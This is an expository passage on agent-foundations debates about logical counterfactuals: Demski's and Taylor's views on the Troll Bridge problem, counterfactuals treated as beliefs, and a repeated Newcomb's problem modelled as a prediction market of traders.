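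Demski extended the example to show how the agent could fail to learn. The extended example has, for each number N, an agent that makes an exception and goes right if it has played at least N rounds and gone right in at most 1/N of them. If a tenth of the worlds with such agents have very high payoffs, there will probably be a high-payoff world by about N = 10. Whenever the real agent has gone left more than 90% of the time, it sees that the agent in that world would now go right, and it does the same to avoid proving that it is a different agent. Demski admitted that this was a loose argument about how such an agent might reason.

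Taylor answered that the alternative is stranger. If an agent that maximizes some quantity considers an action that does not maximize it, a logical counterfactual requires supposing that the action does. In Taylor's view, it is easier to imagine that the agent maximizes something else or is not a maximizer. Taylor conceded that the proposal has much in common with evidential decision theory and resembles the smoking lesion problem.

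A reader suggested imagining a smaller change, in which the agent's code is A′, identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as a version of the proposal, but warned that a troll could punish an agent for acting on an inserted exception. The suggestion also brings back the question of which other programs to change, such as whether a twin that runs A would run A′ in the imagined world. Taylor's wider proposal leaves this question to the agent's world model, which assigns expected observations to each policy and so, as Taylor says, already contains counterfactuals about policies.

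Another reader was content to leave the choice open. On this view, anyone reasoning about a supposition has to delete some of what they know, and there are often several reasonable ways to do it. This may disturb a philosopher looking for the one true meaning of a counterfactual, but it lets a designer choose the edits that suit the purpose.

### Counterfactuals as beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski gives up the search for correct counterfactuals but still holds that some are more rational than others. Demski builds on Eisenstat's proposal to treat counterfactuals as beliefs that must satisfy certain constraints.

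Demski distinguishes this view from what he calls the inferential theory, on which an agent should suppose an action the way it would add new information. Proof-based conditioning does this by adding A() = a to the axioms. Demski was surprised that Taylor's nonrealism combined this view with the inferential theory, since they start from different intuitions. He thinks the inferential theory fails because it leads almost inevitably to staying off the troll's bridge, but that a purely permissive theory of counterfactuals gives the agent too little reason to learn.

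His repeated Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the large one, shows why. Two hypotheses compete in the agent's internal market. When the agent seems equally likely to do either, they predict:

| Hypothesis | Taking only the large box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents are fixed whatever the agent does | $5 | $6 |
| The contents depend on the agent's choice | $10 | $1 |

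Suppose the agent takes only the large box and gets $10. The second hypothesis was right about that action, so it ought to gain influence. But the traders have also bet on what taking both boxes would have paid, and those bets stay open after the choice. The market still favors fixed contents, so it puts that payoff at $11, and a trader who bet on $1 loses money.

As a remedy, Demski suggests cancelling and refunding every bet about an action that the agent does not take. The traders who predicted $10 would then keep their winnings, and the agent could learn from experience the part of the graph that connects its choice to the contents of the box. But if the agent proves that crossing the bridge leads to disaster, an ordinary conditional bet on a good outcome given crossing becomes worthless, and the Troll Bridge argument goes through. Demski would need bets that do not automatically lose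 their value after such a proof, which means rejecting the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. He had not constructed such bets, and thought they would probably still need the chicken rule.

This approach assumes less about the graph, but it requires the agent to face similar choices many times, get accurate feedback about its payoffs, and be able to experiment without risking disaster. Demski suggests that a human supervisor could also give feedback on the actions an agent did not take, concentrating on the expectations that look most wrong. The supervisor would then be judging what those actions would have led to, as a modeller does when drawing the arrows of a graph.
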